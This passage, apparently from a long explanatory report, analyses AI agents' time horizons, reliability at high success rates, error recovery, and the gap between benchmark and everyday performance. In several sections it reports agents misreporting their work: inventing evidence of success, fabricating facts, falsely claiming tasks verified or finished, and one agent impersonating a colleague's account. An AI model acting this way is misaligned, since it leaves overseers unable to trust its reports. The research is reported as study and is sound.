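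Zhao applied this to METR's published run-by-run results. None of the more than 600 combinations of model and method gave an interval wholly above 2, so the results did not support the falling rate that Hamilton and Ord described. For the five strongest models in the original task set, passing a task twice was only as hard as passing a task 1.2 to 1.35 times as long once, and every interval lay below 2. This comparison paired runs from different batches, since runs that METR launched together might fail together because of, say, a server fault.

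The result depends on more than the arithmetic. Runs of a task must be independent, the spread of difficulty must be the same at every length, and METR's curve must have the right shape. On METR's newer task set the evidence is also weaker: nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below 2 when Zhao used all tasks, but none did when only tasks timed by real people counted. To read any of this as a rate that rises within a task, one must also assume that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one, which METR's data can't test. The alternative is that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. Zhao recommends running agents on the same task cut to several lengths. (AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, and Zhao reports having checked the proofs and results.)

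The proof that the curve alone can't show the failure rate within a task is much firmer than the estimates for particular models. Ord reversed his view because of an inference that the curve doesn't support. His original half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate, might still hold within each task, though Zhao's estimates, if anything, suggest that the rate rises.

Anyone who wants the same job done repeatedly needs to know how agents do over more than two runs. Zhao cites a preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría (2026), who fitted curves to estimate the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of passing four times in a row. Averaged over models, that length is shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon by a factor of 2.33 on METR's original tasks and 2.39 on the newer ones. At that ratio, the 16-hour agent in the example would have a 50% chance of four straight successes on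 tasks of about seven hours. The factor would be 4 if agents failed at a constant rate within every task, and 1 if they always solved some tasks and never solved the rest.

The measured ratio falls between those cases. This agrees with METR's finding that GPT-5 always solved a third of tasks, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. A 99% horizon averages over all three groups, so it can be a few minutes even for an agent that does some particular kind of two-hour job correctly every time.

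### Other ways of fitting METR's data

Jonas Moss (2026), whose analysis Zhao summarises, gives each task its own difficulty, which varies around the level its length would predict. This produces two 80% horizons. The first is the task length at which the agent succeeds in 80% of runs on a task of typical difficulty. The second is the length at which it succeeds in 80% of runs on tasks picked at random, and it is about a tenth as long because some of those tasks are unusually hard. The second is the relevant figure for somebody who hands an agent whatever comes in. Unusually hard tasks matter even more at 99%.

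Nguyen and Fithian kept a single scale of difficulty but let difficulty rise unevenly with task length. Their curves predicted unseen tasks better than a version of METR's on all twelve measures. As the first section described, difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. The worked example's estimates for 99% and 95% reliability, 2 to 4 minutes and 22 to 29 minutes, sit at the two ends of that range. If difficulty is also this flat for the strongest agents, one of them might succeed at nearly the same rate, say 97%, on 3-minute and 25-minute tasks. Its 95% horizon would then be longer than the table suggests and its 99% horizon shorter. A difference of a percentage point or two in the success rate could move either horizon from one end of the range to the other.

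Errors in the human times affect every horizon at once. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in those times throughout the calculation, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. AI wrote nearly all the code for this analysis. If the times were consistently wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a four-minute horizon at 99% reliability could be anywhere from under two minutes to nearly ten. Counting the attempts that humans failed raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's more able contractors had worked on the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

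### The objection to the 50% bar

Most of the excitement about time horizons concerns the 50% figure. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph by exceeding what METR could measure. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that this was true only at an arbitrary level of success, and that METR's tasks would leave plenty of room to measure the model at 80% and more at 95%. He argued that reliability is the key problem with generative AI, and that a graph based on 50% success does not address it. He wrote that nobody has data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether those curves will keep rising.

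He is right about the level, since on any of the curves above, an agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% has a 99% horizon of minutes. He is also right that the existing tasks still measure the 80% horizon, which at three or four hours is well within their range.

METR's published view is that the 50% and 80% trends are similar and that trends at higher reliability should follow them. This view concerns the rate of growth, so it is compatible with Marcus's point about the level. METR and Marcus disagree about whether progress at 50% is a guide to progress at 99%.

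The best support for METR's expectation is a test that its researcher Alexander Barry ran for the March 2026 note. METR normally fits a separate steepness β for each model. Barry fitted one β for all models, which predicted results on unseen tasks better, and Nguyen and Fithian reproduced this finding. If all models share one steepness, each model's 99% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the two grow at the same rate. Some of the lag in the 80% horizon during 2025 would then be noise, as Ord also suspected about Opus 4.5.

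Fitting each model separately gives very different results. In Zhao's version, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon three and a half times as long as o3's but a much shallower curve. Extended to 99%, the curves give o3 about 70 seconds and Opus 4.6 about 20 seconds, which would make the newer model worse at the simplest work. METR's recalculation for Opus 4.6 shows that this result depends heavily on a few failures on short tasks, so the shared steepness is probably the better guide. But the shared steepness describes the range where METR has plenty of failures to count, and it can't show that rare failures on easy tasks become rarer at the same pace as common failures on hard tasks.

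If the trends run parallel, agents reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length a fixed time after they reach 50%. In 2025, Ord estimated that delay at about four years, assuming a constant failure rate and a doubling time of seven months. For the example 16-hour agent and a doubling time of four months, the delay is two years on the constant-rate curve, about two years and seven months on the log-logistic and nearly three years on the Weibull. An agent that completes 99% of 16-hour software tasks would then arrive between early 2028 and early 2029.

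## Why do agents fail more on longer tasks, and how do they recover?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that it never repairs. Agents repair many of their mistakes, more than half in one large sample of desktop tasks, so success falls with length more slowly than it would if every mistake caused failure. Long runs often fail because the agent forms a wrong idea early on, about the task or about what it has already done. It can then keep working for a long time even though its own record contains evidence against that idea.

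### If every step had to succeed

Count each action, such as opening a file or running a command, as one step. Suppose that an agent gets 99% of its steps right, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of getting through n steps is then 0.99^n:

- 10 steps: 90%
- 100 steps: 37%
- 500 steps: 0.7%

This is the constant-rate curve from the previous section, with steps in place of minutes. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls it a useful baseline but not a confirmed law. The curve's weakest assumption is that one mistake makes the whole task fail. But an agent that mistypes a file name gets an error message and tries again.

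### Adding repairs

Let e be the chance of a mistake at each step and r the chance that the agent later repairs it. Only unrepaired mistakes now count, so:

p = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

If an agent makes a mistake on one step in 100 and repairs none of them, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a lasting mistake. If it repairs half its mistakes, that chance rises to 61%.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured how often agents make such repairs. They found 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents using desktop programs and websites. Two language models labelled the errors and three researchers checked every label. An error counted as repaired only if the record showed that the agent had removed the obstacle without help. Agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. The median repair took two steps on the desktop and three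 on the web, though one took 78.

Here are some of their repair rates in the formula, with an invented error rate of 1% per step throughout:

| Agent | Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 0% | 37% | 69 |
| GPT-5, web tasks | 32.8% | 51% | 103 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop tasks | 45.6% | 58% | 127 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop tasks | 65.9% | 71% | 203 |
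| Invented | 90% | 90% | 693 |

Sonnet 4.5 could work through 60% more steps than Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its chance of success fell to 50%, even though it didn't make fewer mistakes. The gains also grow as the share of mistakes an agent repairs approaches 100%. Raising that share from 90% to 95% halves the unrepaired mistakes and so doubles the length of task the agent can manage. This may partly explain why horizons have grown so fast, since Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth partly to better handling of mistakes.

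The formula is still too simple, because it assumes that every unrepaired error makes a run fail and every repaired one does no harm. The data fit neither assumption. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs when they repaired all their errors, 18.0% when they repaired some, and 20.6% when they repaired none. So some errors are harmless, and runs fail for reasons other than the errors that the researchers labelled. The higher completion rate after full repair doesn't prove that repairs cause success, because an easy task makes both more likely.

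*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) is less encouraging, reporting that 69.5% of runs that contained a mistake never recovered to solve the task. This figure counts whole runs, which averaged about six mistakes each, while Duan and colleagues' rate counts single errors. Language models judged the runs and attributed 46% of first mistakes to reasoning and planning. Faulty actions made up 24% of first mistakes but 45% of all mistakes, because many followed from an earlier error.

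A single repair rate doesn't show this difference. Suppose an agent makes a slip on 0.9% of steps and a wrong assumption on 0.1%. It repairs nine in ten slips, because an error message follows, but only one in ten wrong assumptions. Slips are nine times as common, but each kind leaves an unrepaired mistake on 0.09% of steps.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

The multiplication also assumes that steps are independent. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on chains of requests to online services, where each request depends on earlier ones. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when it attempted them one at a time. Multiplying gives a pass rate of 35% for a chain of 20, but the model passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks the end of the chain and the earlier results that later segments need, so a harmless mistake in the middle doesn't count. The rest arises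 because a model that can handle the early segments of a chain can usually handle the later ones. On this account, a longer chain mainly raises the chance of including a segment the model can't do.

Tau-bench, an older test that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2024, shows the same pattern across repeated runs. An agent plays a customer-service worker who talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database, for example to refund a purchase or rebook a flight. The test introduced the pass^k measure, which is the chance that an agent completes a task in all of k runs. GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks in a single run and 25% in all eight runs. If each run of each task had had an independent 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been 2%, so GPT-4o, like GPT-5 on METR's tasks, must have completed a fair share of them quite reliably.

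Later researchers found that the test also had errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) kept only the other 26, and the agents' accuracy rose significantly.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that success falls faster with length than multiplication predicts. They gave ten open models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, sorted by the time a person would need. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 runs in all. The "pass@1" in the title means success in a single run, which is still what the main curves plot. The table gives the averages for the simpler scaffold. Its last three columns are partial scores, which give credit for completed pieces.

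| Human time | Runs passed | Software | Web research | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 min | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5–30 min | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30–120 min | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Over 2 h | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The software score halves while the document score hardly changes. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to human time being a poor guide to the number of steps. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, while a software task of the same length may need 15 to 25.

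Their evidence that success rates fall faster than multiplication predicts is weaker. They assume that a long task has about four times as many steps as a short one. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of short runs, which predicts 0.758^4, or 33%, on long tasks, but it passed only 22.2%. The same calculation gives the opposite result for eight of the ten models. DeepSeek V3 should have passed 74% of long tasks and passed 84.8%. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce that result, as the previous section explained. The limits on each run, including caps on steps and text, also affect long tasks most, so some of the decline may come from agents reaching those limits.

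### A wrong assumption near the start

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer.

They then had Claude read 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents answering research questions, and trace each failure to its origin. In the 88 runs where they could measure when the fatal error occurred, it typically came 18% of the way through. The most common errors, at 42%, were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as stating a fact the agent had never looked up. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,794 runs by coding agents, likewise found that the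 first error usually came early and its symptoms appeared much later. Both successful and failed runs contained errors, but agents in the successful runs recovered from them.

In 72% of Wang and colleagues' runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 34 runs the agents responded to a problem, usually by changing the plan or trying again, but they never fully removed the error. They typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

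These figures come from failed runs only, so they can't show how often agents recover. A language model did all the labelling, and no human checked its labels in the first version. In 59% of the 88 runs, the model's choice of origin fell within one step of the decisive mistake that human labellers had marked.

Returning the agent to a checkpoint, a state saved just before the error, would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. A restored agent may also repeat actions it has already taken in the outside world, such as payments.

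A reviewer with a fresh view looks more promising. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, more than any other control. They based this on records of past runs and never tested it by rerunning the agents with a reviewer. The reviewer would also need access to the evidence, because one that sees only the worker's account would miss what the worker overlooked.

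The simplest precaution is to look before acting. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared coding agents and found that those that read the relevant code before editing and put more effort into checking succeeded more often. The difference shows within the first ten steps. But each agent kept the same habits whatever the task, so reading first may be typical of better agents rather than the reason they succeed. The study did not test whether making a hasty agent read more would improve its results.

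### Stale context and drifting notes

If the scaffold shortens the record of earlier steps and leaves out an instruction not to touch a certain folder, the agent no longer has that instruction. An agent's notes can also go out of date, for example when it writes down which version of a file is current and the file later changes. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* that an agent's reliability can therefore change after deployment even if the model doesn't, as the agent compresses its history, draws on a growing memory and revises facts.

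The second scaffold that Khanal and colleagues tested gave the agent a notepad and showed it all of its saved notes at every turn. On tasks of over half an hour, four of the ten models scored about the same with the notepad and six scored worse, with Kimi K2.5 falling from 0.85 to 0.71 on the partial score. The researchers attribute this to the steps and text used up by writing and rereading notes. The result is good evidence against a notepad that keeps growing on tasks that mostly fit in the model's view, but weak evidence about week-long work, where an agent can't keep everything in view.

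Another remedy is to split the task and start each part with a fresh context. Khanal and colleagues call splitting the most effective way to improve reliability and project a gain of 13 percentage points for DeepSeek V3. The projection assumes the model would finish the whole divided task as often as it finishes one short task, but the model has to finish every part. If DeepSeek V3 passes each of four parts 92.9% of the time, it passes them all 74% of the time, less than the 79.8% it achieved on undivided tasks of over two hours.

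Splitting pays when something checks each part. Suppose that a perfect test follows each part and the agent gets a second, independent attempt if it fails:

- one part: 1 − 0.071² ≈ 99.5%
- all four parts: 0.995^4 ≈ 98%

Real gains would be smaller, because tests miss some faults and an agent that fails a task once often fails it again for the same reason. But the calculation shows why a checkpoint is much more useful with a test.

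### Stopping before the work is done

An agent decides when its run ends, so if it wrongly believes it has finished, a mistake it could have repaired becomes final. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an analysis by Mehta (2026) of 1,750 runs on 50 tasks. One of the four models submitted work in every run, but its success rate under an outside check was only 44%. In *Failure as a Process*, 26% of failed runs ended with the agent inventing evidence of success. The inventions began when the agent could no longer recover, so they resulted from the failure and did not cause it.

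The remedy is a test that the agent doesn't control. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes how Advani (2026) compared agents' claims of completion with automatic checks of the outcome. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) reports that false claims were about a tenth as common in the one area where an independent simulator could verify the state of the system. This is the largest gain these studies link to a check, but the areas of work also differ in other ways, so the check may not explain all of it. A test of the final result also misses errors in the agent's account of what it did.

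Checks can also do harm. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* tested a gate that stopped a run whenever the agent left out a required progress marker. Missing markers ended 22.7% of runs, often while the agent was still clarifying the request, while premature claims of completion ended only 1.6%.

The scaffold can also make an interrupted run look complete. In 26 of 58 runs by one team of agents, the model provider's content filter blocked the lead agent and ended the run. In 25 of these, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Wang and colleagues found that the people who labelled the runs blamed an agent other than the lead in 21 of them.

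### Misread instructions

In ten of the 95 failures, a managing agent garbled the task or replaced it with another before passing it to its team, which then answered the wrong question. A written plan doesn't help if it describes the wrong task. Wang and colleagues favour a fixed statement of the goal, the limits and the conditions for accepting the result, which workers and reviewers can consult directly. They judged that this would have addressed 67% of the failures, but again did not test it.

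Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five paraphrases of each task to test their sensitivity to wording. Most models coped well when tools timed out or returned errors, but many did noticeably worse when a request was reworded. Anyone who plans to reuse an instruction should therefore try several phrasings.

### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They used the 26 sound tau-bench tasks and 165 from GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Their twelve measures fall under four headings:

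- consistency: whether repeated runs end the same way, with similar actions and costs
- robustness: whether the agent copes with faults, changed data formats and reworded requests
- predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its results
- safety: how often it breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are

Reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy. The overall reliability score, which excludes safety so that averaging doesn't hide rare disasters, rose moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their average confidence came closer to their success rate. Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

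The consistency measure partly explains the slow progress. An agent that passes a task in a fraction q of its runs scores (2q − 1)² on that task, so passing all five runs and failing all five both score 1. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it three times in five, it has improved, but its score falls from 1 to 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't simply repeat accuracy, and this one doesn't, but it can stay flat while agents improve on hard tasks.

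The researchers asked each agent, after it had finished, how sure it was, and checked whether it was surer of its successes than of its failures. Newer models have generally become better at telling the two apart on tau-bench. On GAIA they have not, and some of the latest are worse, so an agent's stated confidence is a poor guide to which of its answers a person should check.

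## Do long horizons on tests carry over to everyday work?

Long horizons on tests carry over only partly to everyday work. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI finished a little under half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's newest tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person about a working week. Some of that gap arises because the two measurements differ in whose hours they count and who decides that the work is done. The rest seems to be real, and it is probably widest where no program can check the result.

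### Success rates inside OpenAI

On 18 November, OpenAI published figures on tasks that its own researchers gave to coding agents. Between March and October, the share that agents finished without anyone stepping in rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The length of each task is an estimate of how long a human would take, and nobody timed people on these tasks. In a September report, OpenAI said that an AI system it calls an "agentic classifier" judged whether agents had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome could not be established, along with any point on its chart that had fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It revised the method for its November report, so the two reports may not match exactly.

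The exclusions could matter a lot. Suppose researchers hand over 100 tasks and the classifier can label only 60 as successes or failures, with a success rate of 46%. The true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 28%, if every unlabeled task failed, to 68%, if every one succeeded. The unlabeled tasks probably lack a clear test of success, and other evidence suggests agents do worse on such tasks.

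Counting only unaided successes, on the other hand, can understate how useful an agent is. In the September data, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that needs one remark from a researcher halfway through an afternoon's work is still useful, but that work doesn't raise the November figure. OpenAI could announce in September that it had an automated "research intern", able to do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, because its definition of the term includes human direction.

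Success varied far more by type of work than by task length. The figures below come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some rows cover broad categories of work, and others cover single activities.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
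| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

Measured horizons are longest in software, yet the bottom three rows are all software. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with a scoring program, whereas code that serves a model to users has to fit a large system that other people keep changing. Monitoring a training run may take a person hours, but it involves few decisions, so the human time probably overstates its difficulty.

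Two changes at OpenAI that don't depend on the classifier give some support to the high figure on technical questions. Its researchers have been posting less in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for help, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting.

The rise since March is harder to interpret because researchers also changed what they delegated. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain it. But OpenAI also found that researchers delegated more high-level work over time. If October's four-hour tasks were harder than March's, the figures understate the improvement.

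### Naam's sixteen minutes

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that such data contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. By his reading, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Google published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

Naam's figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he adjusted it for failures that may not be the agent's fault, such as ambiguous or impossible requests and errors in the agent's tools. He says the uncertainty in these adjustments doesn't change any of his overall conclusions much.

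OpenAI's published rates lead to a similar number without any adjustment. If we treat the two-to-four-hour tasks as 2.8 hours long and the four-to-eight-hour tasks as 5.7 hours (the geometric middle of each range), METR's formula passes through both points and gives the horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
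| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's four. The 80% horizon hardly moves, much as METR's 80% figures stalled during 2025. But the 80% row is a long extrapolation from two points. If the October rate on the shorter tasks were 44%, the 80% horizon would be 9 minutes, and at 48% it would be 26 minutes.

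Naam then compares these horizons with those predicted by his rule of thumb, that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. He calculates that the predicted horizons, roughly nine hours at OpenAI and six hours at Google, are 33 and 41 times the real ones. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

His more important claim is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By the five-point rule, the 80% horizon should have grown almost fourfold between March and October. In the table it grew by about 30%, and even if we use the 26-minute figure, it only doubled.

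### How much of the gap is real?

Part of Naam's 33-fold gap may come from whose time is counted. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled newcomer to the code, who can need 5 to 18 times as long as a maintainer. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, dividing by those ratios shrinks the gap to between two- and sevenfold. If they assume a newcomer, the correction doesn't apply. Naam knows about this effect, but he puts it at tenfold at most and says the gap is much larger.

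His predicted horizons are also conversions from an index, not METR measurements. The longest 80% horizon METR had published before November was three to four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Four hours is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. This is only a rough check because the models come from different companies, but it suggests that the conversion accounts for part of the 33-fold gap.

If the 33-fold gap is real, it equals about five doublings. At one doubling every four months, everyday work would trail the tests by about 20 months, which would delay the forecasts but not refute them. This argument fails if the gap keeps widening, so the dispute is about whether horizons grow as fast in everyday work as on tests. Naam's evidence for a widening gap covers June to October at one company, at a reliability level that depends heavily on how agents do on short tasks. That is too little to establish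 a trend, though nobody has published better data from inside a laboratory.

METR's study of Anthropic seems to point the other way. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and readers can't see much of the evidence that it considered most useful, because Anthropic redacted it. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the study as a sign that AI may soon drive its own improvement. He notes that including unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

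Naam, citing the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, replies that higher spending may explain much of the acceleration. Even if the acceleration is entirely genuine, it doesn't contradict him, because METR measured it on clearly defined tasks and he argues that progress on such tasks doesn't carry over to everyday work. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* quotes a critic who defends short timelines by pointing to the exponential growth in METR's horizons and other measures. That argument assumes the gains carry over, which Naam disputes.

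Despite their low reliability, agents are still useful to the people in Naam's data. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would hypothetically give up to keep frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. These staff may value agents mostly for work that is quick to check.

Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. In one example, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Anthropic's percentage is a share of total work, so it can't be converted into OpenAI's success rate on assigned tasks, or the reverse.

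### Work that passes the test but not the reviewer

In 2025 METR studied whether work that passes automatic tests is also acceptable. It tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the work that METR's reviewers examined was ready to use as it stood. Typical faults were missing documentation, too few tests and untidy code.

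A later METR study used SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real bugs reported in open-source projects. According to the software blog emptysqua.re, the people who maintain those projects would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. Some broke unrelated code, some ignored the project's conventions, and some didn't fix the bug. At that rate, an agent that scored 60% would have produced acceptable fixes for about 30% of the bugs.

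If reviewers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, an agent that passed every test would produce acceptable work only half the time, and any weaker agent would have no 50% horizon at all. That is too pessimistic as a forecast, because reviewers probably object less often to short, simple changes, and the agents in the study could not respond to comments, which human contributors normally can. As emptysqua.re notes, a rejected first attempt might become acceptable after some back-and-forth, but that takes a competent reviewer's time.

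OpenAI's researchers describe the same problem. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, and that some of the people OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop". An automatic classifier could easily have counted some of this work as a success.

Errors get through even in mathematics, which is easier to check than most fields. In October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others.

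### Tasks that need judgment

In November 2026, METR added tasks that can't be scored automatically. According to Newsroom America, in one task models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The first result may partly reflect METR's high standards. Its staff design evaluations for a living, and many proposals from human outsiders might not have interested them either. The philosophy task is more informative because it has a human comparison. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who also worked on the reliability study in the previous section, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed the new tasks but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

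One plausible reason for the weakness is that reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. If so, training will keep improving agents faster at work that tests can measure than at work they can't, and the horizons will become less representative of everyday work as they grow. Another possibility is that general ability carries over with a delay. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting human-level AI. The best attempts to measure it are odd experiments, such as simulated vending machines and a real café and shop run by AI managers.

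### Are METR's tasks too tidy?

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's chart gives almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He starts from differences between test tasks and everyday work that METR listed in its 2025 paper. In the tests, a program scores every task. The agent doesn't have to work with or against other agents, rarely has to economise on a limited resource, and can usually make a single mistake without ruining the result. The environment also stays much the same unless the agent changes it.

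METR turned such differences into 16 "messiness factors" and scored its tasks on them. On the messiest half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been METR's headline result because these tasks are closest to real work.

The 30% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it averages over tasks of many lengths, so it cannot be compared with a horizon. The models also date from early 2025 or before, when the best 50% horizon was about an hour. METR found that models were improving at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. This counters the claim that the trend is an illusion, but it leaves unclear how long the horizons are on messy work. The 16 factors may miss much of what makes real work messy. For example, all of the tasks were scored automatically, so this comparison could not have revealed the difficulty with judgment that METR found in November.

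Witkin also worries that models have seen some of the tasks before. He could check 35 of the task families in HCAST, the largest part of METR's original set. Eleven had published solutions, and another ten had public tasks. A model that remembers an answer will look more capable than it is, more so on some tasks than others. METR has since replaced or changed many of these tasks, so the problem affects the older horizons most.

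His complaint about the human times is less convincing. METR paid people by the hour, which he says rewarded them for working slowly. But it also paid bonuses. On a task that takes people two hours on average, someone earning $100 an hour received an extra $100 for succeeding and another $200 for being the fastest. Working an extra hour would earn them $100 but could lose them the $200 bonus. Only people who didn't expect to be the fastest had a reason to work slowly.

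### Does length matter as much outside software?

Horizons are useful because success falls as tasks get longer, as it clearly does in software. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), by the research group MIT FutureTech, tested whether this holds more widely. The group drew more than 3,000 tasks that a language model can do in text from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People who do those jobs made more than 17,000 evaluations of the models' work.

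MIT FutureTech compared two ways in which automation might arrive. If success falls steeply as tasks get longer, automation arrives in "crashing waves", with models going from failing to succeeding on tasks of one length, then on somewhat longer ones. If success hardly depends on length, it arrives as a "rising tide", with models improving gradually on tasks of all lengths. The study found little evidence of waves and considerable evidence of a tide. On tasks that take people three to four hours, models succeeded about 50% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and about 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

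METR's 50% horizons in mid-2024 were still only minutes long, but the two results measure different things. The workers judged whether a piece of writing was minimally good enough for the job, while METR's agents had to produce work that passed a strict test, often after many dependent steps. A report that takes a person four hours to write may take a model one long answer. Khanal and colleagues' document tasks showed the same flat pattern.

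When the curve is this flat, a time horizon is almost meaningless. For a hypothetical agent that succeeds on 70% of ten-minute tasks and 60% of eight-hour ones, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 280 hours, or seven working weeks, and an 80% horizon of five seconds. Both numbers are calculated correctly, but neither would help anyone decide what to delegate. It would be far more useful to know that the agent fails about a third of the time whatever the task length, and which tasks it fails on.

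MIT FutureTech projects that, if recent trends continue, models will reach success rates of 80% to 95% on most text tasks by 2029, again at the minimally sufficient standard. Near-perfect success would take several more years. The projection therefore doesn't imply quick automation of work in which failing one time in ten is serious.

### How long people let agents run

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied what users actually allow agents to do, using millions of interactions, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The median stretch of work lasted around 45 seconds before the agent stopped. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

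Claude Opus 4.5, which came out during that period, had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours. The difference is smaller than it seems, because the 45 minutes is the agent's running time, while the horizon is based on how long tasks take people. Still, the difference suggests that few users were giving agents work near the limit measured in tests. The increase was fairly smooth and didn't jump when Anthropic released a new model, so growing trust and more ambitious requests probably contributed.

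New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with several hundred sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong, which works only if the person can see what the agent is doing and recognise a mistake.

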